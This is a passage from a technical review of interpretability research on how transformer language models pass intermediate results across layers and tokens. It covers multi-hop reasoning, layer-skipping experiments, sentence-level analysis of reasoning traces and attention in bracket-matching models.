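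How much of this gain comes from reading higher layers is unclear. The models with back attention were trained on the task and the comparison models were not, and even an ordinary component might have learned the question format and stopped answering with the bridge entity. A fair comparison would train the same number of new weights without access to higher layers. An experiment on three-number sums comes closer to this. All versions of a 7-billion-parameter model received the same kind of training, with back attention at a different layer in each. Accuracy peaked at 93.2% with back attention at layer 6 and declined steadily at higher layers. This suggests that reading higher layers helps, at least for arithmetic.

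*Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) studies two-hop questions in a looped language model, which also avoids the one-way order by running the same layers several times. Larger standard models have also improved without such changes. In January 2026, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reported that Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions without writing any steps, while Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. The drop with a third hop is consistent with models running out of layers, but each further fact is also another chance to make a mistake.

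### When the answer appears before the bridge

Longer chains are a harder test of the sequential account. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the same Patchscopes method to questions with two to four hops. They used GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Llama 3 8B, and examined questions where the model answered the full question and each individual hop correctly. If models solve chains one hop at a time, the first bridge entity should appear before the final answer, and the gap should grow with the number of hops.

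In Llama 3 8B, it shrank and then reversed:

| Hops | Mean first layer, first bridge at the subject | Mean first layer, final answer at the last token | Questions where the answer came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 | 37.2% |
| 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 | 46.0% |
| 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 | 69.8% |

The subject is the entity named in the question, such as "Imagine". The last column covers only questions where both entities were decodable, including 116 of the 275 four-hop questions. Liu and colleagues call the reversal "layer-order inversion".

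The order of layers matters because a layer can't use the output of later layers. If the answer is already present at the last token in layer 4, but the bridge entity first appears at the subject's position in layer 5 or 6, the model can't have derived the answer from that representation of the bridge entity.

The evidence for inversion is narrower than the paper's conclusions suggest. In these averages, the final answer precedes the first bridge only for four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B. In GPT-J, the bridge for four-hop questions first appears at layer 5.37 on average and the answer at 9.47, though the model got only 42 such questions right. The paper also says that it finds no inversion for two-hop questions, which is true of the averages but not of the individual questions, as the 37.2% figure shows.

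Random hits are a particular concern in such early layers, where Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Patchscopes can produce noise, including common countries and cities that happen to match an entity in the chain. They therefore repeated the analysis after removing the 90% of texts least similar to the question. The four-hop order remained, but the gap shrank from 1.37 layers to 0.78 or 0.17, depending on how they applied the filter. A more direct check would be to count how often equally common but wrong entities appear in the same layers.

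### Recall and extraction

To explain inversion, Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many associated facts at once, and that attention in deeper layers extracts the relevant one. Recall happens "vertically", as successive layers add facts at one position, and "horizontally", as later tokens gather more context. By the last token of a long question, the combined words may make an answer likely before the model has worked out the intermediate steps. They compare this early guess to intuition. They treat an answer's probability as a sum over several routes, including a hop-by-hop route and direct recall.

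To test whether the early guess matters, they added random noise to the subject's embedding, saved the resulting activations and copied them one at a time into a normal run. In GPT-J, disturbing the early layers at the last tokens lowered the probability of the correct answer more than disturbing the subject's position did, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, the last tokens mattered much less than the subject.

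These results don't match the inversion well. On average, the answer comes before the first bridge in Llama 3 8B, but the early layers at the last tokens have the stronger effect in GPT-J. In the model with the clearest inversion, the early answer may be present but have little influence, like the intermediate value at some positions in the small model with latent thoughts. The noise test also can't show that the last tokens held the answer, because it removes all information about the subject from the chosen activation, whether that information is a guess at the answer or just the identity of the song.

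Liu and colleagues also reinterpret the earlier interventions. They propose that blocking attention to the last token in early layers weakens its recall of the answer, and that back-patching strengthens that recall by putting richer vectors into early layers. They ran no new knockout or back-patching experiments to test this. Under both accounts, back-patching should repair some failures, so the repairs don't favour either. The knockout results fit the new account less well, because Biran and colleagues mostly detected transfer in the middle layers. In LLaMA 3 8B, they first detected it at layer 10 on average when the model answered correctly, well after an early guess would have formed.

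The accounts overlap. Biran and colleagues say that other routes probably exist besides theirs, and Liu and colleagues include hop-by-hop reasoning among the routes they propose. Shi's insertions are good evidence that a hop-by-hop route is available for two-hop questions, because the model answered according to the inserted entity. It is much less certain how often models take this route unaided, especially in longer chains. Both sides rely mainly on Patchscopes to establish the order of events, but it can output an entity that the model has not yet computed or never uses.

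Swapping the bridge would separate the two routes better than another comparison of first layers. In a question the model already answers correctly, we could replace the part of the vector at "Imagine" that represents Lennon with the corresponding part for another musician, leaving the song's features unchanged. If the model looks up the bridge's spouse, it should output the other musician's spouse. If it retrieves the answer directly from the song and the wording, it should still output Yoko Ono. Repeating this with three and four hops would show whether the model relies less on the hop-by-hop route as chains grow. It would be hard to find a replacement that changes the performer without changing the song.

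## Whether later tokens use what deep layers computed at earlier ones

Patchscopes and the logit lens can suggest what a vector contains, but not whether later tokens use it. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested this more directly. Without using attention maps, they removed one layer's contribution from the earlier tokens of a text and measured how much the computation at later tokens changed. They mainly found that, in most of the models they studied, later tokens hardly depend on what the upper half of the network computes at earlier positions.

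### Skipping a layer at earlier positions

Let $h_l$ be the residual stream entering layer $l$, so that the layer's contribution (attention and MLP together) is $h_{l+1} - h_l$. The experiment has three steps:

1. Run the model on a text and save the residual stream at every layer.
2. Choose a position $t_s$ and run the text again. At every position up to $t_s$, skip layer $s$, so that $\bar{h}_{s+1} = \bar{h}_s$. Everything else runs as usual, including layer $s$ at the positions after $t_s$.
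3. At the positions after $t_s$, measure how much the contribution of each higher layer $l$ has changed:

$$\frac{\lVert (h_{l+1} - h_l) - (\bar{h}_{l+1} - \bar{h}_l) \rVert_2}{\lVert h_{l+1} - h_l \rVert_2}$$

A value of 0 means that layer $l$ added exactly what it added before, and a value of 1 means that the change is as large as the original contribution. No layer is missing at the later positions, so any change there must have come through attention to the earlier ones.

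The main experiments used Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and ten random problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. For each pair of layers, Csordás and colleagues took the largest change over all positions and prompts rather than the average, because a late layer might matter only in the rare cases when a problem needs a deep computation.

Some decline towards the top of the network is inevitable, since only layers above $s$ can read what layer $s$ wrote. This doesn't explain a drop in the middle, because 39 layers still follow layer 41 and could read the result.

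The drop did come near the middle. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later tokens' computation a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed it very little, except for a few layers at the very top. Predictions at later positions also changed much less when the skipped layer was in the second half.

However, when the researchers skipped the upper layers at every position, including the one making the prediction, the output changed about as much as when they skipped lower layers. The upper layers therefore seem to work on predicting the next token. The logit lens supports this, because its predictions start to converge on the model's final prediction at about the same depth.

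Suppose a model computed the 7 in layer 50 at position 10 and doubled it at position 30. Skipping layer 50 for the tokens up to position 10 should then change the computation at position 30. The experiment showed almost no such effect.

The 8- and 405-billion-parameter Llama models gave similar results. The contrast was weaker but still present in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 models. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, however, the lower layers hardly built on one another's results from earlier tokens. The model started to combine information across tokens only at around layer 40, where a single layer seemed to move most of it. The middle of the network is therefore not a boundary in every model.

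### How much the result rules out

Taking the maximum strengthens the negative result, since even the largest effect of most upper layers was small. But it makes the large effects in the lower half harder to interpret, because one unusual token can produce them. Skipping a low layer may also just corrupt the model's representations of earlier words. The experiment therefore doesn't show that later tokens reuse intermediate results from the lower half, though it is compatible with such reuse. The two-layer multiplication model, for example, appears to store its products in layer 1 and read them in layer 2.

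Ten maths problems are also a small sample. A small change in a residual stream vector can matter too, since turning a 7 into a 9 might alter only a few directions.

The data may also explain part of the result. GSM8K solutions include their intermediate results as text, so later tokens can use that text instead of the deep vectors that produced it. Csordás and colleagues make a similar point about chain of thought, which moves the composition of results out of the residual stream and into the text. Their experiment tests what passes between positions inside the network, so it doesn't measure how much a model relies on steps it has written.

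### Pairs of layers that do pass something on

Skipping a layer also disturbs every layer above it, so Csordás and colleagues ran a second version to find direct links. They subtracted layer $s$'s contribution from the input of one later layer at a time, without letting the change spread:

$$\bar{h}_l = h_l - (h_{s+1} - h_s)$$

(The paper's own formula subtracts $h_s$, which is probably a slip, since that would remove everything written before layer $s$ and leave its contribution in place.)

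For Llama 3.1 70B, the plot of effects on later tokens alone is mostly dark, with a few bright spots. Each bright spot marks a pair of layers where the higher layer's computation at a later token depends strongly on what the lower layer wrote at earlier tokens. The two layers can be far apart. An induction head would produce such a spot.

The bright spots are evidence of specific mechanisms that span several tokens. They are a good guide to which layers to study, but they don't show which heads or positions are involved or what information passes between them.

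### Residual erasure and depth scores

Csordás and colleagues used a method they call residual erasure to test how long the model needs the information at a token. They replaced that token's vector after a given layer with an average vector from GSM8K, left the other tokens alone, and recorded the largest change in the probabilities at the answer tokens.

In Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens in an arithmetic example mattered until about the middle of the network, then stopped mattering at about the same point. If the model had worked through the problem one step at a time, it might have needed the numbers for later steps until higher layers. The pattern was less clear in a two-hop question, but erasing tokens in the upper half again had little effect. In the Qwen models, the tokens mattered until later layers, but the cut-off still didn't depend on which step they were for.

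The researchers' conclusion that no composition is happening goes too far. Erasure shows when the rest of the network no longer depends on a position, but not when it uses the information it took from there. A model could copy all the numbers to the last token by the middle layers and then combine them there one by one. The small path-finding model built its chain of ancestors at the last position in much this way.

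For a more systematic test, they reduced the skipping experiment to a single number, the depth score:

$$d = \frac{\sum_{l} l\, e_l}{\sum_{m} e_m}$$

Here $e_l$ is how much skipping layer $l$ at earlier tokens affects later ones. The score would be 40.5 if all 80 layers mattered equally, and 20.5 if only the first 40 mattered, again equally.

They computed the score for 20 examples at each difficulty level of MATH, a set of harder maths problems, and for each number of hops in MQuAKE, a set of factual questions. It didn't rise with difficulty or with the number of hops. But the score measures only effects on later tokens, so it would miss any extra computation that the upper layers do at the position giving the answer.

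### Late heads that fetch early results

These findings make attention maps from the upper layers harder to interpret. A head in layer 60 may attend strongly to an earlier block, and the model's output may depend on that attention, even though everything useful the head retrieves had already been computed by layer 40.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, had already separated these possibilities in four models with 6 to 7 billion parameters. In one test, they froze the vectors of earlier tokens at a chosen layer, so that all higher layers read the frozen copies. In another, they replaced the vectors with random ones. On simple sums, a model trained for maths did about as well as usual when they froze the vectors halfway up. With random vectors, it did so only when they made the replacement in the top 10% of layers. The upper layers evidently read the earlier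 tokens' vectors, but didn't need anything that the upper layers had added to them.

They also replaced "Italy" with "France" inside the question "What is the capital of Italy?". Doing this in the lower layers changed the answer to "Paris", but when they did it in the top third, the models still answered "Rome". Freezing did more harm on some tasks. When one model had to find answers in a paragraph, freezing hurt its performance unless only the last two of its 32 layers were frozen.

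A method for speeding up language models provides similar evidence on longer answers. He, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *POP*, skipped the last third of the layers for every prompt token except the final one. The upper layers still computed keys and values for those tokens, but from the vectors as they stood before the skipped layers. In another version, the researchers left out these keys and values too, so later tokens couldn't attend to the earlier prompt there at all. The table shows accuracy for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K and on HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several documents:

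| Treatment of the prompt tokens | GSM8K | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 81.5% | 65.5% |
| Last third skipped, keys and values kept | 80.2% | 63.1% |
| Last third skipped, no keys or values | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| Last half skipped, keys and values kept | 78.5% | 34.7% |

Cutting the attention links to earlier tokens ruins the model's performance, but removing what the deep layers computed at those tokens lowers accuracy by only one or two percentage points. A knockout alone would therefore mislead readers about what the late heads retrieve. The number of layers that can safely be skipped also depends on the task. In the last row, skipping half the layers hardly affects accuracy on the maths problems but nearly halves it on HotpotQA.

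Part of the collapse in the third row may come from unfamiliar inputs. Oh, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Shallow Prefill, Deep Decoding*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with the prompt hidden from the top quarter of its layers. The model's average benchmark score was 49.1, against 51.4 for a model fine-tuned normally. Leaving only the first token visible to those layers raised the score to 51.2. A model can thus learn to work with almost no attention to the prompt in its top layers, as long as they can still attend to the first token, which many heads attend to by default.

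Average scores can also hide specific failures, which a test on ten GSM8K problems could easily miss. In *RidgeFill*, Johnston and Smith (2026) ran most of a long prompt through only the first 16 layers of the 64-layer Qwen3.8-27B. For each higher layer, they used a linear map to predict a token's input from its own layer-16 vector. The map can't supply information that the token would have gathered from other tokens above layer 16. The average score on a long-context benchmark fell by only 1.2 to 1.4 points, but the score on one of its tasks, finding the most common words, fell by 10 to 14. In early tests of the method, models asked to retrieve a number from the prompt got every digit right except the last.

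Before claiming that a late head reuses a deep result, researchers should freeze the earlier block at a middle layer and check whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the head may still be retrieving an intermediate value, but one that lower layers had already computed.

### Harder problems in later studies

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, repeated the skipping test on Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and again found that the upper half of the layers had only a weak influence. Models didn't use more of their depth when trained to write long chains of reasoning or when given harder tasks. The summary measures used to compare tasks are unstable, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. By one measure, a small reasoning model had an effective depth of 20 layers on a test of everyday language, 1 on GSM8K and 24 on competition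 maths.

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, argue that such comparisons define difficulty too loosely and average over too many tokens. They gave models short family stories with 2 to 10 relations, such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth." The models then completed "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's" with a single token.

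In several of the larger pretrained models, the logit lens showed correct answers a few layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. The researchers also changed one relation in a story, for example from "brother" to "father", and patched in vectors from the original. In longer stories, information about the changed word spread to other positions at lower layers.

This may explain part of the disagreement. The depth score rises only if the important layers are higher up. If a model handles a longer chain by starting to combine information earlier, it uses more layers, but its depth score could stay the same or fall. But the evidence for pretrained models is limited. In simple stories about siblings, information also reached the last token earlier when the chain was longer, but this didn't happen in stories with more varied relations.

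The effect was clearer in smaller models that Curth and colleagues fine-tuned on the task. These models passed information about earlier relations into the vectors of later family words before the question appeared. Models with all their weights fine-tuned did this throughout their depth. This looks more like storing partial results for later use, but the patches show only that information about a relation passes through those words, not that the words hold the combined relation.

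### The effect of training

Standard pretraining seems to be part of why later tokens make so little use of deep results. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models that started shallow and gained copies of their middle layers during training. In the same skipping test, later tokens depended more on the upper layers than in a normally trained model of the same final size. The grown models also did better on reasoning tasks. In *From Growing to Looping*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026) also found higher depth scores in models that run the same layers repeatedly.

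Csordás and colleagues saw a related difference when they trained small models from scratch on arithmetic. In the few examples they examined, later steps of a calculation used more layers, especially when the models were trained to predict only the answers and not the questions. Fine-tuning a pretrained Llama model on the same kind of data changed little beyond the last one or two tokens before the answer. The model that follows chains of variables, also trained from scratch on a single task, likewise used results that the upper half of its layers had computed at earlier positions.

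## Links between sentences in long reasoning traces

When a model writes out its working, it can pass a result to later steps through the text. The small models that write down every intermediate value use a fixed layout, so researchers know in advance which token each step should read. A large language model's working on a hard maths problem has no fixed layout and can run to more than a hundred sentences, including plans, calculations, expressions of doubt and repeated checks.

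In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) treated each sentence of a reasoning trace as a block and looked for links between the blocks. They mainly studied R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before it answers. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten MATH problems, which gave twenty traces averaging 144 sentences. A thought anchor is a sentence with an outsized influence on the rest of the trace or on the answer. The researchers measured influence in three ways, starting with attention.

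### Receiver heads

For one head, let $S_j$ be an earlier sentence and $S_i$ a later one. The researchers averaged the attention weights over all pairs of tokens:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{1}{|S_i|\,|S_j|} \sum_{t \in S_i} \sum_{s \in S_j} A_{ts} .$$

This is the block score divided by the number of tokens in the earlier sentence. Averaging each column of this matrix gives $v_j$, which measures how much the rest of the trace attends to sentence $j$ through this head. The average includes only sentences $i$ at least four after $j$, because sentences attend to their close neighbours anyway.

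Some heads spread their attention over many sentences and others concentrate it on a few. To tell them apart, the researchers computed the kurtosis of the scores:

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \left( \frac{v_j - \bar{v}}{\sigma} \right)^4$$

where $\bar{v}$ is the mean of the $n$ scores and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. The fourth power makes a few extreme scores count heavily. In a trace of 100 sentences, a head that attends to only one of them has a kurtosis of about 98. If ten sentences share the attention equally, it is about 8, and if fifty do, it is 1. The heads with the highest average kurtosis are the receiver heads.

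The same heads tend to be receiver heads across different parts of the data. A head's kurtosis in one half of the data correlated at 0.67 with its kurtosis in the other half. Receiver heads also tend to give high scores to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between their scores. But the average for randomly chosen heads is 0.45, so much of this correlation comes from something that affects heads in general, such as a sentence's position.

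### Disabling the heads

Bogdan and colleagues tested whether receiver heads matter by disabling them while the model, which has 1,920 heads, solved 32 problems 16 times each. As a control, they disabled the same number of other heads in the same layers.

| Heads disabled | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without control heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
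| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Disabling 128 heads made no significant difference in either condition. The gap at 512 heads is statistically significant (p = 0.02), so receiver heads seem to matter more than other heads in their layers. The test is still imprecise, because disabling a quarter of the model's heads does great damage whichever heads they are, and a wrong final answer doesn't show what information the disabled heads would have retrieved.

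Later experiments have not settled this. A small follow-up, *exploration of counterfactual importance and attention heads*, disabled receiver heads on a single problem with 12 new solutions. Planning sentences then had about twice as much influence on the answer, and calculations had less. But disabling random heads also made planning more influential. In a newer model, Qwen3 14B, disabling receiver heads had no significant effect.

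*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) used a more specific outcome in a study of models that reason in writing to count items in a long text. The researchers disabled selected attention heads and measured whether the model still got the next item right. Disabling enough of these heads reduced accuracy more than disabling random heads from the same layers. This is closer to a test of retrieval because it measures the next item the model has to retrieve, rather than an answer that may come thousands of tokens later.

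### Plans receive more attention than calculations

Bogdan and colleagues had a language model sort the sentences into eight types, of which calculations were the most common (33%). But receiver heads attended more to sentences that state a plan, express doubt or backtrack ("Wait, I made a mistake earlier"), or check earlier work.

The same sentence types scored highest in a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, although the differences were smaller. For this model, the researchers averaged over the top 64 heads instead of the top 16 because this made the differences clearer. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applied the procedure to a 7-billion-parameter model, and many of the high-scoring sentences were again about planning or self-reflection. However, the pattern may be particular to maths. A five-day project on legal reasoning by JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz, *understanding reasoning with thought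 anchors and probes*, found that the thought anchors identified by resampling, the second of the three methods, centred on facts.

The scores are calculated in a way that puts computed results at a disadvantage. So even if later sentences attend mostly to plans and doubts, we can't conclude from the scores that these sentences make little use of computed results.

Averaging attention over a sentence's tokens gives short sentences higher scores for the same retrieval. Suppose a later token retrieves one number from a 30-token sentence, with an attention weight of 0.3 on a single token and 0 on the other 29. The average is 0.3/30 = 0.01. In a five-token sentence, it would be 0.3/5 = 0.06.

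Averaging over the tokens of the later sentence dilutes the signal again. If only one of its 20 tokens attends to the number, $M_{ij}$ falls to 0.0005. Near the end of a 3,000-token trace, a head that spread its attention evenly would give every token about 0.0003, so this strong and precise retrieval scores only slightly above the uniform baseline. If only one of 100 later sentences uses the number, the column average falls to 0.000005.

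If every later token attends to each token in a short planning sentence with a weight of 0.001, the sentence's score is 0.001. This is 200 times higher, even though no token attends to the sentence strongly.

Most results are probably used by only a few later steps. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mapped which earlier steps each step depends on or responds to in 1,260 traces from five models. Steps had between 1.3 and 2 incoming links on average. Each link joins an earlier step to a later one, so the average step also links to only about one or two later steps. An average over a hundred later sentences is therefore a poor way to detect the use of a result.

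The method also selects the wrong heads for finding reused results. In the small parity model, one head always attends to the marker that ends the input, and another attends to each input in turn. If we treat each token as a sentence, the first head has nearly the highest possible kurtosis, although it only locates the end of the inputs. The second fetches the inputs the model needs, but it attends to each one once, so its scores are almost flat and the method would never count it as a receiver head.

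A sentence's position also affects its score. With 144 sentences of equal length, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives sentence 10 more than twice the score of sentence 100, because sentences early in the trace divide their attention among fewer sentences. Different types of sentence also tend to occur in different places, and those that check earlier work are mostly in the second half. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that position confounds the scores and report that exploratory tests gave no sign that it invalidates their findings, but they only corrected for it by ignoring nearby sentences.

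A high score for a sentence without numbers doesn't rule out reuse either. The vectors at "That seems correct" can contain a result from the previous sentence, just as the vectors at commas contain partial paths in the path-finding model. A head that attends to "That seems correct" might be retrieving the number.

### Attention to individual tokens

In *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) analysed individual tokens rather than averaging over sentences. They ran a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems and averaged the attention maps of the 30% of heads that attend furthest back. They used this averaged map to measure how much attention each token received from tokens well after it.

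The tokens with the highest scores included intermediate results, definitions, and points where the model chose what to do next. This fits the idea that sentence averages hide attention to results, but Li and colleagues base their description on examples and don't count how many of these tokens were results. Peaks in the scores coincided with those of receiver heads 61% of the time, compared with 22% by chance.

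They also replaced single tokens with other likely ones and let the model continue. The new text shared fewer words with the original when the replaced token was among the most attended (a similarity of 0.53) than when it was among the least attended (0.63). The most attended tokens therefore tend to matter more for what follows. But replacing a token changes the text itself, and many of the least attended tokens may be filler words that would matter little regardless of how the heads worked.

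### Resampling a sentence

Bogdan and colleagues' second measure of a sentence's importance needs no access to the model's internals. They cut the trace just before the sentence and let the model continue 100 times. They selected the continuations whose first sentence differed in meaning from the original, and compared the final answers in those continuations with the answers the model gave when the original sentence stayed in place. A bigger difference means a higher score. Sentences expressing plans or doubt again scored higher than sentences containing calculations.

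Resampling can also measure how one sentence affects another. The effect of sentence $i$ on a later sentence $j$ is the share of continuations that contain a sentence like $j$ when $i$ is kept, minus the share when $i$ is resampled. A calculation can affect more than the sentence right after it. One problem asks how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. In sentence 63 of an incorrect solution, the model calculates the difference as 187 − 98 = 89 (the correct answer is 90). Keeping this sentence raised the chance of the next one, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference", by 0.24, and the chance of a check twelve sentences later by 0.28.

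Resampling underestimates the importance of many other calculations, because the model usually produces the same result again. If the text contains 8 × 5, nearly every continuation will give 40. Even when the replacement sentence is about something else, the model can calculate the 40 one sentence later, so a result that is essential to the answer may still appear unimportant.

The method also takes a lot of compute, since a trace of 144 sentences requires 14,400 continuations. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* therefore trains probes to predict a sentence's importance from the model's internal vectors. Bogdan and Macar's group has continued to use resampling. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) argue that interpreting a model's reasoning requires resampling, because the text up to any sentence determines only a distribution over possible continuations.

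### Suppressing attention to a sentence

The third measure is an attention knockout. The researchers left the text unchanged but blocked all later tokens from attending to one sentence. They then measured how much the model's predictions changed at each later token, using KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The strength of the link between the blocked sentence and a later sentence is the average change across the later sentence's tokens.

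This directly tests whether later sentences depend on attention to the earlier one. However, it also puts the model in a situation that never occurred in training, as Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge. A change in predictions also doesn't show whether the missing sentence supplied a number, a plan or wording.

The three measures agree only weakly:

| Measures compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
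| Receiver-head attention and resampling | 0.22 |
| Receiver-head attention and suppression | 0.19 |
| Suppression and resampling, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 |
| Suppression and resampling, nearby pairs only | 0.34 |

Receiver-head attention and resampling were positively correlated in 18 of the 20 traces, so the association is probably real. But with a correlation of 0.22, one measure accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

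The measures disagree partly because they measure different things. Attention scores show where heads read. Suppression shows how much the predictions for a fixed text depend on access to a sentence. Resampling a sentence shows how the text after it would have developed differently. Suppose sentence 5 contains a plan, sentence 6 carries it out and sentence 50 uses the result. Resampling sentence 5 may remove the result from the trace. Suppressing sentence 5 leaves the result in sentence 6, where the model can still attend to it when predicting sentence 50. Nearby sentences have fewer sentences between them that could carry a result in this way, which may be why suppression and resampling agree better at short distances.

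Sampling noise also weakens the correlations. With 100 continuations in each condition, the difference between two shares near 50% has a standard error of about 0.07, which is larger than many of the effects between sentences. In the page-numbering problem, the researchers describe four effects on one later sentence as sizeable, but these range from 0.06 to 0.12.

Distance, however, could make the agreement look better than it is. If both effects fade as sentences get further apart, the measures will correlate even if neither identifies the right sentence at a given distance. Lee and colleagues found evidence of this problem when they used suppression scores to predict their annotated links in a 32-billion-parameter model's traces on competition maths. The scores did better than chance, but not significantly better than choosing the nearest steps. The annotations are an imperfect standard,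 since language models made most of them. They also describe how the text reads, which may differ from how the model produced it.

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compared suppression with a method that deletes each earlier sentence from the text and measures how much less likely the later sentences become. They tested both methods by deleting the sentences each ranked highest and adding up the loss in log-probability. On MATH problems with the same 14-billion-parameter model, the deletion method scored 256 and suppression 221. The test favours the deletion method because both use the same intervention. Suppression still did much better than asking language models to rank the sentences, which scored at most 170, so it captures some of the model's dependence on earlier sentences that a reader of the text would miss.

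### Counting the binary digits of a base-16 number

Bogdan and colleagues applied all three methods to one trace, in which the model works out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first answers 5 × 4 = 20. But 6 is 0110 in binary, and the number's leading zero doesn't count, so the correct answer is 19.

In sentence 13, the model proposes converting the number to decimal instead. By sentence 32, it has multiplied each 6 by its power of 16 and added the results to get 419,430. This lies between $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ and $2^{19} = 524{,}288$, so the binary number has 19 digits, which the model states in sentence 41. It then flags the conflict with 20, repeats the conversion, gets 419,430 again, and suggests in sentence 66 that leading zeros don't count.

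| Method | What it picks out |
|---|---|
| Resampling | Sentence 13, the proposal to convert to decimal |
| Receiver heads | Sentences 20, 34, 42, 46, 59 and 64, among others |
| Suppression | Links 12 → 43, 43 → 65, 12 → 66, 32 → 46 and 32 → 59 |

In the resampling results, the model's chance of success had been falling since sentence 6, then rose sharply at sentence 13. Many of the alternatives sampled in place of sentence 13 continued the digit-by-digit approach and led to the wrong answer.

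The sentences that receiver heads attend to most mostly begin a stage of the work or comment on it. For example, sentence 20 is "Let me compute each term", and sentence 46 is "Wait, let me check my calculations again". Bogdan and colleagues note that many of these sentences also appear in the suppression links, but 46 and 59 appear there as the later sentence in a link. A receiver score measures how much attention a sentence gets from later ones, so we should compare it with the earlier sentence in each link. Those earlier sentences are 12, 32 and 43, and none of them is among the six sentences above, although 43 comes right after 42.

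The links are of different kinds. The researchers describe sentences 12, 43 and 66 as a pattern of self-correction, in which the model questions an answer, finds a discrepancy and resolves it. The text does read that way, but shared wording could also explain the link from 12 to 66, and more simply. Sentence 12 raises the possibility that "any leading zero" might affect the count, and no other sentence mentions leading zeros until 66. Suppressing sentence 12 removes the only earlier use of the phrase, so sentence 66 would become less predictable even if the link involved only the wording.

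The link from sentence 32 to sentence 59 is a better candidate for reuse of a computed value. The model writes sentence 59, "That seems correct", just after getting 419,430 for the second time. If that sentence reflects a real check, the model has to compare the new result with the old one.

The paper's list of links probably omits some cases of reuse. In sentence 42, the model writes that it earlier thought the answer was 20, so it presumably drew on the earlier calculation, yet the paper lists no link to that sentence. The 20 appears in both sentence 8 and sentence 11, so suppressing either one leaves the other available. Suppressing one sentence at a time will often miss the reuse of results that the model has written down twice, and models that reason at length often repeat their results.

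Changing the number would be a better test. We could stop the trace after sentence 33, replace 419,430 with 219,430 in the two sentences that state it, and let the model continue. The new number lies between $2^{17}$ and $2^{18}$, so it has 18 binary digits. If the model then answers 18, it has used the printed result. Changing the number in only one of the two sentences would help show which one the model uses, though a model trained to check its work might detect the contradiction and start again.

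A similar change would test whether the second conversion is a real check. Its last four lines repeat the additions from the first conversion almost word for word, so the model may have copied them. We could keep the original trace up to the point where the model adds the terms again, but replace every earlier 419,430 with 219,430. If the model then writes 219,430, it has copied the result it was supposed to check. If it writes 419,430, it has redone at least the last addition.

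## What attention maps cannot show: balanced brackets and averaging

In a long reasoning trace, nobody knows in advance which earlier sentence a step should use, so it is hard to tell whether an attention map is misleading. Bracket matching is easier to check because it has a well-known method. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, trained small transformers on this task and compared their attention maps with that method. The models predicted nearly every bracket correctly, but most of the maps looked nothing like the method.

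### Matching brackets with a stack

A Dyck language is the set of all correctly nested strings of brackets, usually with several types of bracket. It includes "[()]" but not "([)]", where the round bracket closes while the square one is still open. The model reads the start of a string and predicts the next bracket. At most one closing bracket can be correct, the one that matches the most recent unclosed opening bracket.

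A person can keep track of unclosed brackets with a stack, a list where items are added and removed only at the end. Each opening bracket goes onto the stack, and each closing bracket removes the last item. After "[()", only "[" remains, so the next closing bracket has to be "]".

A transformer could imitate a stack with a head that always attends to the last unmatched opening bracket. Earlier researchers had seen this attention pattern in some trained models, and others had proved that a transformer can solve the task this way.

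### The balance condition

Wen and colleagues analysed a two-layer transformer whose first layer outputs only each bracket's type and depth (the number of brackets open at that point). In the second layer, a head adds weighted vectors from the earlier brackets, and the network rescales the total to a fixed length. An MLP then predicts the next bracket.

Once a bracket has closed, the pair no longer affects what can come next. The balance condition requires each matched pair to add nothing to the total:

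$$A_{\text{open}}\,u_{\text{open}} + A_{\text{close}}\,u_{\text{close}} = 0$$

Here $A$ is the attention weight on a bracket and $u = W_O v$ is the vector the head would add if it put all its weight there. (The formula leaves out a step that centres the vectors.)

The condition is necessary because a string can contain the same matched pair any number of times. If each copy left something behind, the remainders would add up until, after rescaling, they outweighed the bracket that the model still had to match, and the model would fail on long enough strings. Wen and colleagues prove this, and they also prove that a network satisfying the condition can predict optimally at every length if its other parts are suitable.

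The condition restricts the product of weight and vector, so the weights themselves can vary widely. If the head gives an opening bracket three times as much weight as its partner, the partner's vector must be three times as long and point the opposite way. The ratio of weights within a pair must be the same for every closing bracket that attends to the pair, but different pairs can receive very different amounts of attention.

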